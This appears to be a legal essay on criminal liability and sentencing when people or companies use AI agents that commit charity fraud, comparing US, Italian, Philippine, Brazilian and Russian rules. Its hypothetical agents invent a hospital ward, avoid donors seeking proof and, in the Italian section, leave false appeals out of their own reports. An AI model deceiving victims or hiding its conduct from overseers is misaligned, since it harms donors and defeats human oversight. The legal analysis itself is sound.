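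Fear of blame could also discourage the employee from stepping in. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, describe American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting an AI's recommendation. If jurors think similarly about fundraising, an employee who overrules the agents takes a personal risk they could have avoided by letting the agents continue.

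Some of the blame can even fall on the victim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 American mock jurors to divide the fault for accidental harms involving AI between the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the AI itself. About 36% gave some fault to the AI. The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in between 27% and 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers measured the shift.

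This experiment concerned civil negligence, where a victim's share of the fault can reduce their compensation. In a criminal case, a donor's failure to check whether the charity exists is no defence to fraud. But a judge who feels that the delegator deserves only part of the blame should ask who deserves the rest.

### Is the leniency a mistake?

One view is that people are wrong to judge indirect harm more leniently. *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) provides the best evidence for it. In one experiment, 150 people judged a drug company that either raised the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill, or sold the rights to a smaller firm that raised the price to $15. People who read about only one case rated the company more unethical when it raised the price itself (6.85 out of 10, against 5.05), although patients paid less. People who saw both cases thought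 selling the rights was worse. Similar stories about toxic waste and air pollution produced the same reversal.

Two further experiments kept the final price at $9 and varied what the company knew and controlled.

| What the company did | Each person judged one case (518 people) | Each person judged all four (43 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sold the rights, with no mention of what it expected | 5.85 | 4.56 |
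| Sold the rights, knowing the buyer would raise the price | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Hired another firm to sell the drug at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

People who judged a single case were more lenient towards indirect harm even when the company knew about and arranged the price rise. When people compared all four cases, this leniency almost disappeared, except where it was unclear what the company expected. Paharia and colleagues conclude that the leniency is a bias. They also suggest that people may think of blame as a fixed amount, so that blaming a second wrongdoer leaves less for the first. In criminal law, however, two people who commit a murder together can both be fully guilty of it.

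Experiments with powerless go-betweens also support this view. *Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary* found that selfish dictators were punished less for delegating even when their decision ruled out any fair outcome. *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* reports that people can avoid blame by delegating to someone with no power. These delegators don't seem to deserve any credit, since they had settled the outcome themselves.

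The other view is that leniency often reflects a real difference. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) points out that people who carry out a plan have their own thoughts about how to achieve it and cause the result directly, so it makes sense to hold them responsible too. Someone who hands over a decision also may not know what will happen.

Bartling and Fischbacher measure a player's responsibility by how much their move raised the probability of the unfair outcome. If the probability was p before the move and q after it, the share of responsibility is (q − p)/(1 − p). A dictator who delegated to another person had a share of only 0.02, because observers had thought an unfair split almost as likely before the dictator moved as after. This measure explained punishments better than measures based on the outcome or on the players' intentions.

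In the fundraising example, the measure does not lower the delegator's share just because they delegated. In version A, nobody would otherwise have deceived the donors, so p is 0. Ordering the fraud made deceit almost certain, so q and the delegator's share are both close to 1. In version C, if the chance of deceit was only 1% after the delegator released the agents, the share is 0.01.

Each view is right about some cases. Not knowing what the agents would do, or being unable to stop them, can make a delegator less blameworthy, and people still blame such delegators less when they compare cases carefully. Distance alone doesn't reduce blameworthiness, so most of the leniency disappears once people know what the company expected and controlled. As Paharia and colleagues acknowledge, careful comparison isn't always better, because it can draw attention to whatever is easiest to compare. But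 nobody has a good argument for punishing fraud less just because an AI agent sent the fraudulent emails.

The case for leniency is also weaker with an AI agent than with a human helper. A human helper who knowingly lies to donors deserves blame, so observers may be partly right to shift blame to that person. An AI agent has no guilty mind, so if observers shift blame to it, no one is held responsible for that share.

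### From cents to prison sentences

None of these experiments can show how many people would commit fraud through AI agents. In the die-roll game, participants could gain 25 cents by breaking a rule, with no risk of arrest and no victim they could picture. Someone who would do that may never consider taking $200 from a donor. Köbis and colleagues note that the game predicts some behaviour outside the laboratory, but their examples, such as fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices, are mostly much less serious than a $600,000 fraud. The tax game is more realistic because cheating takes money from a charity, but the amounts were small and nobody faced prosecution.

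The studies of observers have a similar limitation. Losing 1.31 points instead of 4.27 saved a dictator about $7. The experiment doesn't justify cutting a 46-month sentence by the same 69%, to about 14 months. Answers about blame may not even predict punishment. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found different patterns in the punishments people chose and in their statements about responsibility.

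Judges may also think differently from students and online volunteers. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a study in which people answered questions about a fictional legal decision made with AI, states that its results don't directly generalise to legal professionals. Judges see many cases, hear both sides and can refer to sentencing ranges, all of which should encourage comparison. But a judge who has never sentenced anyone for using AI agents has few similar cases to compare, and may judge more like the people who read about only one drug company.

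### Checks for a judge

Before settling on a sentence, a judge could make the missing comparison by writing down what the delegator would deserve for sending the same false appeals personally, with the same knowledge and the same losses. Any reduction for using agents should depend on a specific fact, such as a payment limit that failed. Version A has no such fact. In version B, the judge should compare the delegator with someone who personally forwards another writer's appeals despite warnings that they may be false, not with someone who invents the lies.

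It also helps to ask why the delegator left so much to the agents before deciding how serious the offence is. In another of Paharia's experiments, people who first considered whether the drug company had sold the rights to avoid bad publicity rated it 5.42 out of 10 for unethical conduct, compared with 4.40 for people who considered this afterwards. But the researchers had only suggested that motive. A prosecutor could influence a judge in the same way by speculating, so the judge should look for evidence of a motive in the instructions, the logs and the delegator's messages. A message asking a colleague how to word the target so that "nobody can say we told it to lie" would be such evidence, but an instruction that was short because the delegator was busy would not.

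The judge should also ask what each person involved did, knew and could have prevented, starting with the delegator, rather than divide blame into percentages that include the AI. What the judge finds about one person doesn't reduce another's guilt, and no share of the blame is set aside for the agents or the donors.

If someone's job was to supervise the agents, the judge should find out what that person could see, how much time they had and whether they could stop the campaign. An employee who had two days to check 40,000 appeals and no authority to switch off the agents had very little control, even if they signed the approval form. But the moral crumple zone does not excuse an employee who found the invented children's ward, could have stopped the appeals with one click and did nothing.

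## Judging a company that delegates to AI agents

Many delegators will be companies. A company can commit a crime, but it has no mind of its own to hold purpose or knowledge. American courts therefore apply respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), a doctrine that treats what an employee does and thinks on the job as the company's own act and state of mind. Courts borrowed the doctrine from civil law, and the US Supreme Court approved its use in criminal cases in 1909.

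The law professor Diamantis (2021) explains in *Algorithms Acting Badly* that the employee must have acted within the scope of the job and with some intent to benefit the company. Both conditions are easy to meet. An employee who disobeys orders can still be acting within the scope of the job, and benefiting the company can be a minor aim, even if no benefit results.

Suppose a fundraising company employs 20 people to write appeals and forbids them to make anything up. One of them falls behind on a target and invents a children's ward for an appeal. That employee meant to deceive donors, partly for the company's benefit, so the company can be guilty of wire fraud despite its instructions. If the company instead replaces all 20 with AI agents, under the same target and ban, and the agents invent the same ward, nobody at the company intended to deceive anyone, so no one's intent can be attributed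 to the company.

### When no employee has the intent

Respondeat superior still applies when an employee plans the crime and software carries it out. Diamantis describes retailers on Amazon Marketplace who agreed to match their prices for posters and programmed their algorithms to do it. Although the algorithms then ran largely by themselves, the Justice Department had no trouble charging executives, because people had made the agreement. A company whose manager orders the fraud in version A is in the same position.

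In version B, the company would be considered reckless because the manager ignored the log, but recklessness is not enough for wire fraud. In version C, no employee was at fault, so there is no fault to attribute to the company.

Some courts pool what different employees know. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, the First Circuit held that if three employees each know one part of a reporting requirement, the bank knows all of it. Few other courts have adopted this rule, and it wouldn't help if only the agents had the information that the children's ward does not exist. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes ways to measure what a company knows through its AI systems, so that courts could examine the results.

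Diamantis gives several reasons why prosecutors may not find a guilty programmer. The programmers often work for a different company. Large teams write the software, and perhaps no single person's contribution is enough to cause the harm. The harm can also come from an unexpected interaction between one company's software and the way another company uses it, even if nobody made a mistake.

A company can be convicted when an employee commits a crime, but usually not when an algorithm does the same thing. Diamantis, in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct*, worries that this gives companies a reason to automate before the technology is safe. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis 2022) adds that some companies are already automating quickly to limit their liability. It is hard to know how much liability affects the decision, because saving on wages is reason enough to automate. But the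 law should at least not reward a company for replacing employees whose crimes it would have had to answer for.

### Treating the agent as an employee

Diamantis would close the gap by treating some algorithms like employees. The proposal has to cover both a state of mind and an act. For the state of mind, *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) starts from the idea that a company's thinking can take place partly in its AI systems. If a company uses algorithms in employees' roles, Diamantis would have courts treat it as having the same mental state as a company whose employees behaved the same way.

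To decide whether the company committed the act, Diamantis would ask if it has substantial control over the algorithm and seeks substantial benefit from it. Control matters because a company can prevent harm only from something it controls. Shareholders ultimately bear a fine, and the benefit requirement makes this fairer because they pay for an activity meant to profit them.

The fundraising company would meet both conditions. It instructs the agents, can switch them off and keeps a share of the donations. If its agents sent thousands of appeals for an invented ward and avoided donors who asked for proof, a court would ask what intent it would infer from the same conduct by human fundraisers. The court would probably infer an intent to defraud and attribute it to the company.

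A person who describes the same imaginary ward to 3,000 donors almost certainly knows it is imaginary, but an agent might do so because someone entered the wrong hospital in a database. The company should therefore be able to use the agents' logs to show that the pattern had an innocent cause.

In *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, Brady objects that an AI system doesn't intend to benefit the company in the way an employee might. Brady also thinks it is misleading to compare AI with a rogue employee, because the AI's conduct is inseparable from the company's design. Brady would instead treat the AI as part of the company. That description fits a system that a company builds and trains for its own use, but fits less well when a small charity rents an agent whose behaviour it had no part in designing.

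Renting an agent also makes it harder to say who the employer is. The charity gives the agent its task, but the developer trained the model and collects a fee, so both might have substantial control and benefit. Diamantis prefers a flexible standard because companies would divide up control and profit to narrowly avoid a precise rule. That is a real risk, but a company also needs to know in advance whose crimes it will answer for, especially when the penalty is a criminal conviction.

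A more basic objection is that respondeat superior is already too broad. Diamantis reports that critics think it punishes companies unfairly for wayward employees and makes them spend too much on preventing misconduct. Extending it to agents would make the company in version C guilty of fraud even though it took reasonable care. However, that company would already be guilty if a human fundraiser had told the same lies despite the same care. Convicting a company without personal fault is also less troubling than convicting an individual, because nobody goes to prison. The objection therefore supports reforming the doctrine for employees and agents alike, but gives little reason to exempt only companies that use agents.

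One possible reform, which Jennifer Arlen argues for and Mukherjee and Chang cite, is to make a company's liability reflect how much it invests in monitoring and policing itself. Diamantis (2023), in *Vicarious Liability for AI*, concludes that most available ways of holding one party responsible for an algorithm's harm fail a set of reasonable criteria. *Reasonable AI*, also by Diamantis, proposes an alternative, an objective negligence standard based on how often humans and AI systems cause the same kind of injury.

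### The culpability score

US sentencing law already adjusts a company's punishment based on the quality of its oversight. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), Chapter Eight of the federal guidelines, gives each convicted company a culpability score.

| Circumstance | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 5 |
| Senior staff took part in the offence, condoned it or were wilfully ignorant of it | +1 to +5, depending on the number of employees |
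| Similar misconduct in the previous ten years | +1 or +2 |
| Breach of a court order or probation | +1 or +2 |
| Obstruction of justice | +3 |
| Effective compliance and ethics programme | −3 |
| Prompt self-reporting, with full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | −5 |
| Full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | −2 |
| Acceptance of responsibility only | −1 |

Only the largest of the last three reductions applies. The judge then multiplies a base fine by two numbers that depend on the score to get the bottom and top of the recommended range. The multipliers are 0.05 and 0.2 at a score of 0 or less, 0.4 and 0.8 at 2, 1.0 and 2.0 at 5, and 2.0 and 4.0 at 10 or more.

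Suppose two fundraising companies each have 60 employees. At each one, a junior employee hoping to improve the company's results secretly tells its AI agents to collect for a children's ward that does not exist. The agents take $600,000 from 3,000 people. Each company is guilty of wire fraud through its junior employee.

The careful company had tested its agents on trial appeals, compared samples with a list of approved facts every day, and trained its staff to report problems. The employee got past these checks by adding the ward to the list. The careless company had done no testing, and nobody read the agents' logs.

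The offence level is 23 for both companies, as in version A. The base fine is the largest of the company's gain, the loss it caused at least recklessly, and an amount from a table. The 2025 manual's table sets that amount at $3 million for level 23. PolicyRisk reports that the 2026 amendments raised the table's amounts, so current fines would be somewhat higher. The comparison between the companies doesn't depend on the base fine.

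| Company | Score | Range on a base fine of $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 − 3 = 2 | $1.2 million–$2.4 million |
| Careful, and promptly reported the fraud | 5 − 3 − 5 = −3 | $150,000–$600,000 |
| Careless | 5 | $3 million–$6 million |
| Careless, and its head of fundraising ignored warnings | 5 + 2 = 7 | $4.2 million–$8.4 million |

The careless company therefore faces a fine two and a half times as large for the same harm to the same number of donors. A court would normally also order either company to repay the donors, whatever its score.

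The head of fundraising adds two points even without knowing about the fraud. Under the guidelines, a person is wilfully ignorant if they know of circumstances that would lead a reasonable person to investigate, but they don't. This is easier to prove than wilful blindness, because the person need not have suspected anything.

### What counts as overseeing an agent

The Commission wrote its test for a compliance programme with people in mind. A company must set standards, train its staff, monitor and audit their conduct, discipline offenders, and respond when something goes wrong. It must also assess which crimes its business is likely to produce. If its sales staff have some freedom in how they describe a product, for example, the commentary requires the company to take steps against fraud. An agent that writes its own appeals has the same freedom, so the programme should include testing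 and monitoring it. But a company that watches its agents closely and ignores its human staff would not meet the test.

The Justice Department's September 2024 guidance for prosecutors, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, was more specific about AI. Prosecutors were to ask whether a company had assessed the risks of its AI, what controls kept the AI to its intended purpose, how the company compared the AI's decisions with human ones, and how it prevented deliberate or reckless misuse by its staff. These are good questions for a judge too, but the guidance doesn't bind courts, and the Department can change it without legislation. According to Global Law Experts, a single corporate enforcement policy has covered the whole Department since March 2026.

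Other parts of the score fit AI agents badly. The increase for senior involvement applies only to companies with at least ten employees, and its size depends on how many they have. If the careless company replaced 55 of its 60 employees with agents, the two points for its head of fundraising's involvement would no longer apply, and its minimum fine would fall from $4.2 million to $3 million. The definition of staff with "substantial authority" covers only individuals, so it includes a person who can approve contracts but not an agent with the same power.

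One of the Commission's reasons for the increase is that management's tolerance of crime creates a greater risk of further crime in a larger organisation. That risk may be just as great when AI agents, rather than employees, make the organisation large. The number of customers or donors the agents deal with would be a better measure than the number of agents, since a company can divide the same work among five agents or 5,000.

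The larger limitation is that a judge calculates the score only after a conviction. If the agents invent the ward themselves and no employee is at fault, neither company is guilty of wire fraud, and the careless one pays no more than the careful one. Diamantis's proposal and the culpability score would therefore work better together. Both companies would be liable under the proposal for what their agents did, and the judge would use the score to fine the careless one more.

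### Does paper compliance buy leniency?

Critics of compliance credit worry that a company can earn it with a handbook nobody reads. A company that uses AI agents could seek credit in new ways, such as citing a developer's published test results without testing the agents on its own task, or telling the agents to obey the law without ever checking whether they do. It could also assign one employee to approve more appeals than anyone could read.

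The rules for judges are stricter than this worry suggests. The company must have implemented and enforced the programme, and it normally loses the credit if top managers took part in the offence or were wilfully ignorant of it. It also loses the credit if it unreasonably delays reporting an offence it has discovered. The Commission's thirty-year review found that about one in ten convicted organisations had a compliance programme, but only 11 organisations had received the reduction. At sentencing, the more realistic danger is that companies think the credit is too rare to pursue. Prosecutors may be easier to persuade, since they decide whom to charge without a public hearing.

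Some credit for monitoring is necessary because monitoring can also hurt the company that does it. A log full of warnings helps prove that a manager was reckless, while a company that keeps no log leaves less evidence. If monitoring earned no credit, a cautious lawyer might advise the company against it.

AI agents may also make sham compliance easier to expose. Nobody can rerun a training course to see whether it would have stopped an employee from lying. But if the company has kept the model, the instructions and the checks, an expert can rerun the campaign on invented donors and count how many false appeals get through. Agents vary from run to run, so the results won't match the original exactly, but a check that catches almost no false appeals in 100 trials probably didn't work the first time.

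### Could the score work for individuals?

Chapter Eight applies only to organisations, and judges sentence individuals under other chapters. If Chapter Eight's multipliers also applied to prison terms, and the delegator in version A had an elaborate system for checking the agents' work, a score of 2 would cut the bottom of the range from 46 months to about 18. But someone who orders a fraud deserves no credit for checking that the agents carry it out properly.

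The guidelines avoid this result for companies. The score doesn't apply to a company that exists mainly to commit crimes, such as a fake charity. Instead, the judge sets a fine large enough to take everything the company owns, up to the statutory maximum.

An individual would rarely qualify for the compliance reduction anyway. A company can be guilty because of an employee it tried to stop, so it makes sense to ask how hard it tried, but an individual is usually guilty only because of their own fault. The delegators in versions A and B took part in the wrong or ignored it, which would normally disqualify a company from the reduction. The delegator in version C deserves the reduction but isn't guilty of anything. The reduction would help individuals mainly with offences that require only negligence or no fault at all, where someone can be guilty despite having taken some precautions.

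The reduction for self-reporting applies more easily to delegation to AI agents. A delegator who stops the agents early already has a claim to leniency, and reporting the fraud to the police before anyone complains strengthens that claim because it saves investigators a difficult search. This holds for both people and companies, though a person who ordered the fraud should still expect to go to prison.

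## Comparing the laws that raise penalties for crimes committed with AI

Some legislatures have decided that using AI can make a crime more serious. Their rules differ in what triggers a higher penalty, whether the AI must have made any difference to the crime, how much the penalty increases and why. These rules mostly affect the punishment of people who are already guilty, while the Utah and California laws on blaming the AI affect whether someone is liable.

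### Italy's general increase

Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October 2025, added the use of AI to the penal code's list of general aggravating circumstances, which can apply to almost any crime. The text appears in Italy's official journal, the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The offender must have committed the crime by using an AI system, and at least one of three further conditions must hold:

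- the AI was an "insidious means", because of its nature or the way the offender used it
- using it hindered "public or private defence", meaning the ability of the authorities or the victim to protect against the crime
- using it made the consequences of the crime worse.

The criminal law scholar Picotti explains in *I contenuti penali della legge sull'intelligenza artificiale* that an earlier draft required only the use of AI. Under that draft, a swindler who used AI to correct the spelling in a letter would have received a longer sentence. Under the final version, the prosecutor has to show that the AI mattered in one of the three ways. The increase is up to one third, so a judge who would otherwise impose 36 months could add only a few weeks or as much as 12 months.

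The law does not define "insidious". Picotti thinks courts might require only that nobody told the victim they were dealing with an AI, or might also require proof that the system could deceive the victim. The first reading would cover nearly every AI scam, since scammers rarely disclose that they are using AI. The second would require courts to examine the messages, which is a better test of whether the AI made the crime worse.

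### Overlapping increases

In *Gli attuali profili penalistici dell'intelligenza artificiale alla luce della legge n. 132/2025*, Vaccari (2025) calls the new aggravating circumstance for using AI partly redundant, because the Italian penal code already had one for exploiting a time, a place or a victim's condition that hinders defence, and another for making a crime's consequences worse. Vaccari thinks legislators wanted to stress that AI is a special kind of dangerous instrument.

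Picotti finds that the penalty increase also overlaps with the offences themselves. Fraud under Italian law requires "artifices and deceptions", so if the AI's insidious messages were the deception, the increase would punish the delegator for something that every fraud involves.

The overlap with the older circumstances benefits defendants. Picotti points out that if the law had required only the use of AI, judges could have added the new increase to the older ones. Because the new circumstance repeats their conditions, judges should apply only the more specific rule, so the offender gets one increase for hindering defence instead of two.

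Picotti suggests that the best justification for the new increase is the speed and reach of crimes committed with AI, which can suddenly affect an unlimited number of people who may not notice them. But Italian law doesn't require the offender to have intended these effects. Aggravating circumstances generally apply even to offenders who were unaware of them, if their ignorance was negligent.

This matters more for agents than for simpler tools. Suppose the agents in version A start leaving false appeals out of their own reports. If this hindered the police and the delegator should have realised it, an Italian judge could lengthen the sentence. The increase would be hard to defend because the delegator neither ordered the concealment nor knew about it, but the judge could at least keep it small.

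### Crimes where using AI is enough

Law 132 also raises the penalties for three crimes based on the use of AI alone. Deceiving people about how to exercise a political right, such as voting, normally carries one to five years in prison, or two to six if the offender used AI to deceive them. Spreading false news or making sham trades to move the price of unlisted securities normally carries one to five years, or two to seven with AI. For listed securities, the range with AI is also two to seven years, with a fine of €25,000 to €6 million.

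Picotti argues that the choice of offences has no clear logic. He also objects that AI systems already make many ordinary, lawful trades, so almost any manipulation of a modern market could trigger the higher penalty. A higher penalty that applies to nearly everyone who commits an offence no longer distinguishes the worst offenders from the rest. The same could happen with fraud once most people use agents for office work.

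The law was meant to punish market manipulation more severely when it involves AI, but for listed securities it may have reduced the penalty. Vaccari gives the normal range as one to six years, which would make the new range of two to seven an increase. But Picotti notes that a 2005 law had already raised the normal range to between two and 12 years. He thinks courts should now treat that earlier rise as repealed because it is incompatible with the newer, milder range. If he is right, the maximum has fallen from 12 years to seven.

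### An offence of failing to supervise AI

More broadly, Picotti objects that Law 132 relies on new crimes and longer sentences when criminal law should be a last resort. The Italian government rejected this kind of criticism on 10 June 2026, when Justice Minister Carlo Nordio announced a new offence for people who fail to secure AI systems or who tamper with them, if this creates a real danger to life, safety or national security. According to LaPresse, Nordio said the offence did not reflect a "pan-penalistic approach" but filled gaps left by new technology. He said legislators need to anticipate new kinds of harm because criminal law is not retroactive.

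The offence is part of Legislative Decree 160 of 2026, which came into force on 30 September, as Studio Cataldi's *IA* reports. It punishes failing to adopt the technical security measures or human oversight required for high-risk AI systems, a category that comes from the EU's AI Act. The penalty is one to five years in prison, or two to eight if the danger concerns national security, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). Tampering with such a system carries two to six years, or three to ten.

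Unlike the increases in Law 132, this offence can apply before the AI has hurt anyone. Rinaldini (2026), analysing the draft decree in *Intelligenza artificiale*, explains that the offence covers deliberate failures and, with a lower penalty, gross negligence. A water company that let a high-risk AI system control its supply without human oversight could be guilty if this endangered lives. A fundraising company whose staff never opened the agents' logs would not be guilty, because the agents threatened the donors' money rather than their safety.

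Rinaldini worries that courts could interpret gross negligence so broadly that the offence becomes one of strict liability in practice, since even careful operators struggle to predict what a complex system will do. The requirement of a concrete danger limits this risk but doesn't remove it, because a court may find a precaution obvious only in hindsight.

The decree also makes companies liable for the new offence. The draft that Rinaldini analysed did the same for Italy's existing offence of spreading deceptive AI-made images, videos or voices. Under Italian law, a company can be liable even if nobody can identify the individual who committed the offence. Rinaldini thinks this may be particularly important when several people develop, supply, configure and supervise an AI system. It helps close the gap that worries Diamantis, but only for these two offences, and neither covers false written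 appeals to donors.

### One degree higher in the Philippines

The Philippine rule is much broader. Section 6 of the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 raises the penalty by one degree for any crime committed through information and communications technology. A degree is a full step on the penal code's scale of penalties. For libel, that step raises the maximum prison term from four years and two months to eight years.

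In *Disini v. Secretary of Justice* (2014), the Philippine Supreme Court upheld section 6. The court said that crimes committed with this technology differ substantially from the same crimes committed by other means, because the offender often evades identification and can reach far more victims or do more harm. It concluded that this difference justified a higher penalty.

These are the two main arguments for punishing the use of AI agents more severely, but they support a narrower rule than the one the court upheld. Offenders who use technology may often be hard to identify, but section 6 applies to all of them. Someone who insults a neighbour online, under their own name and in front of 20 friends, is easy to identify and reaches fewer people than a newspaper, yet the penalty still rises by one degree. Italy's general increase avoids this problem by requiring proof of an effect in the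 particular case.

Some of the justices disagreed about libel. Chief Justice Maria Lourdes Sereno would have struck down section 6 as it applied to libel, because a harsher penalty would discourage people from speaking freely. Justice Marvic Leonen objected to making libel a crime at all. These objections are much weaker for fraud, since nobody has a right to lie to donors for money.

The increase doesn't always lead to more time in prison. In *People v. Soliman* (2023), which concerned a Facebook post, the Supreme Court allowed a fine instead of imprisonment for online libel.

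### Brazil, Russia and the United States

Brazil's Law 15.123 of April 2025 applies to a single offence, psychological violence against women. It raises the penalty by half if the offender used AI or any other technology that alters the victim's image or voice, so the normal range of six months to two years becomes nine months to three years. The law is a response to deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of a person. A fake nude photograph can humiliate a woman in a way that an insulting message cannot, so the technology is clearly linked to the additional harm.

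Russia's Investigative Committee, a federal agency that investigates serious crime, has proposed making the use of information and communications technology, including AI, a general aggravating circumstance. According to *ИИ станет отягчающим фактором* (Antipov, 2026), it would apply when the technology is the main means of committing the crime or greatly multiplies the harm. The committee's head, Alexander Bastrykin, says that using a phone or the internet would not automatically lead to a harsher sentence, and that courts would consider the role the technology actually played in the crime.

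Bastrykin argues that detailed rules for individual offences would soon be out of date and would miss some crimes, and that a general rule would help deter crime. Life.ru's *СК предложил ужесточить наказание за преступления с применением ИИ* (2026) adds that he is concerned about sharp increases in the number of victims. The proposal was still a draft on 28 July 2026. Russian law already makes it an aggravating circumstance to use tools such as VPNs, which can hide a person's location online, so the proposal would extend an existing approach.

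The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in November 2025, would raise the maximum penalties for several kinds of fraud committed with the help of AI. The QUIET Act, a House bill about robocalls, would double the maximum penalties when someone uses AI to impersonate a person or organisation in a call or text message with intent to defraud or cause harm. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

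| Rule | Trigger | Effect required | Increase | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, general | Using AI in almost any crime | Insidious means, hindered defence or worse consequences | Up to one third | AI is an especially dangerous instrument |
| Italy, special | Using AI to deceive voters or manipulate markets | None beyond the offence | A separate range, such as two to six years | Protecting elections and markets |
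| Philippines | Using information technology in any crime | None | One degree | Offenders are harder to identify and reach more victims |
| Brazil | Using AI in psychological violence against women | Possibly an altered image or voice | One half | Deepfake abuse |
| Russia (draft) | Using information technology, including AI, in any crime | Main means of the crime, or much greater harm | Judge decides within the offence's range | More victims, anonymity and deterrence |

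### The fundraising fraud under these rules

In version A, the choice of trigger greatly affects which offenders face a higher penalty. Suppose one offender writes 200 appeals by hand, another leads five human helpers, a third uses AI agents, and all three send their appeals by email. The Philippine rule would raise the penalty for all three, including the one who took only $3,000 from 15 people. The Russian proposal might also cover all three, because email was the main means of each fraud. Italy's general increase could apply only to the offender who used agents.

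An Italian prosecutor would find it easiest to argue that the agents made the consequences worse, but the law doesn't specify what the consequences should be compared with. The delegator's agents deceived 3,000 people. One person working by hand could have deceived only 15, but five human helpers would have deceived 3,000 too. It seems most sensible to compare the consequences with what this particular offender could realistically have done without AI. A lone swindler would then be more likely to receive the increased penalty than the leader of an existing gang who replaced its members with agents.

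The other two conditions depend on how the agents worked. If the delegator had them change the charity's name after every 20 donors, they would have hindered the police. If they studied each donor's social media posts and invented a child with the same illness as the donor's own, it would be fair to call them "insidious". Forty thousand copies of the same generic email would be neither hard to investigate nor especially insidious, though they might still do a lot of harm.

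The American fraud bill might have little effect on version A. The recommended range of 46 to 57 months is far below the 20-year maximum for wire fraud, so raising the maximum alone wouldn't change that range. A higher maximum matters mainly for the few offenders whose sentences come close to it.

In version B, a US wire fraud charge would probably fail, so there would be no sentence to increase. Italian courts define intention more broadly, and it can include foreseeing a result and accepting it. They might therefore convict a delegator who noticed the warnings and decided to carry on.

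The AI increase could then also apply in version B, since the agents deceived thousands of people and the delegator should have realised how far the false claims were spreading. But the judge should add little to the sentence, to avoid counting twice the danger the delegator accepted.

### Agents and image generators

None of these rules treats an autonomous agent differently from a tool that generates images on request. Law 132 uses the AI Act's definition of an AI system, which covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy" that produce content, predictions, recommendations or decisions, but the size of the penalty increase doesn't depend on how autonomous the system is. The Philippine rule treats the use of an AI agent the same as the use of an email account.

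Brazil's wording was probably meant for image and voice generators. Suppose a man tells an agent to torment his former wife, and it sends her hundreds of cruel messages from invented accounts. He has used AI to cause serious psychological harm, but the agent hasn't altered her image or voice. A court would have to decide whether the requirement that the technology alter the victim's image or voice applies to AI or only to the "other" technology mentioned after it.

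Italy punishes the spreading of deceptive deepfakes that cause unjust harm with one to five years in prison, as Apa and Marchisotti (2025) explain in *Italy enacts comprehensive AI law that establishes human authorship requirement*. Because the offence depends on what the AI produced, it doesn't matter whether a person requested the fake video or an agent decided to make it, as long as the person who spread it had the necessary intent.

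Law 132 comes closest to recognising the importance of autonomy where it directed the government to clarify the rules on criminal responsibility for offences involving AI, taking into account how much control the offender actually had over the system. Picotti complains that the law gave no clear guidance on how to do this. A rule based on actual control would presumably help delegators whose agents acted unpredictably. But if those agents made the consequences worse, delegators who were still guilty could receive longer sentences under the general increase.

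Courts could reconcile the two rules by asking what replaced the control the delegator gave up. *Disini* doesn't help with this because it concerned whether the Philippine increase was constitutional, not how to sentence someone whose software acted autonomously. Two months after Law 132 took effect, Vaccari expected Italian court decisions to show whether the new penalties were proportionate.

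## Drafting a sentencing enhancement and checking that it works

Between July 2024 and April 2026, American officials tried to write a federal sentencing increase that addressed AI. The attempt failed, but its critics identified most of the problems a better rule would have to solve.

### The Justice Department's request

In July 2024, a few months after Lisa Monaco compared AI to a firearm, the Justice Department's Criminal Division wrote to the Sentencing Commission. It recommended that the Commission consider an increase for any defendant who used AI while committing an offence, preparing for it or trying to avoid arrest. The increase would have covered every federal offence, whether or not the use of AI was sophisticated or took any special skill. In the letter, the Division did not define AI or suggest how many levels to add.

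Judges could easily apply the rule in version A, but they would also have to apply it to a burglar who asked a chatbot for directions to the house. The Department wanted to signal early that criminals who exploit AI will face higher penalties. That goal doesn't explain why this burglar deserves more prison time than one who used a paper map.

The same letter describes a rule that may have been too narrow. In November 2023, the Commission had added a two-level increase for certain dealers who passed off fentanyl as a legitimate medicine while avoiding learning the truth about it. Courts applied it to one defendant in the first two months. The Department blamed the requirement that the dealer had "represented" or "marketed" the pills as genuine, since dealers rarely say anything so explicit. Two months is a short test, because most people sentenced then had probably committed their crimes before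 the increase existed. But a rule about AI agents could fail in the same way if it applied only when the delegator had spelled out exactly what the agents should do.

### "Advanced or emerging technologies"

In December 2025, the U.S. Sentencing Commission proposed rewriting the sentencing increase for sophisticated means instead of creating one for AI. It had heard complaints that judges were applying this increase to commonplace technology, and the Justice Department wanted it to apply beyond fraud, tax and money laundering. The Commission offered a choice between a general increase for all offences and a revised increase for the offences that already had one.

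Both versions defined sophisticated means as committing or hiding an offence in a more complex way than is typical for that kind of offence. The definition did not mention AI, but it gave the use of "advanced or emerging technologies" as one way to do this. The Commission also asked for comments on optional wording, including a phrase that would limit this to uses "not routinely employed by everyday users".

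It is unclear whether the delegator in version A would have met this definition. Giving agents a target and a fake charity is not complex, though what the agents do next may be. The definition also depends on a comparison with typical offences, so if most charity swindlers start using agents, a delegator who uses them will no longer qualify, despite doing the same thing to donors.

### Creativity and culpability

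NACDL, the main association of American criminal defence lawyers, opposed the new definition. Its *Comments to the US Sentencing Commission on Proposed 2025-2026 Amendments* (2026) argues that an unusual use of technology may show creativity, but that culpability depends on a person's state of mind.

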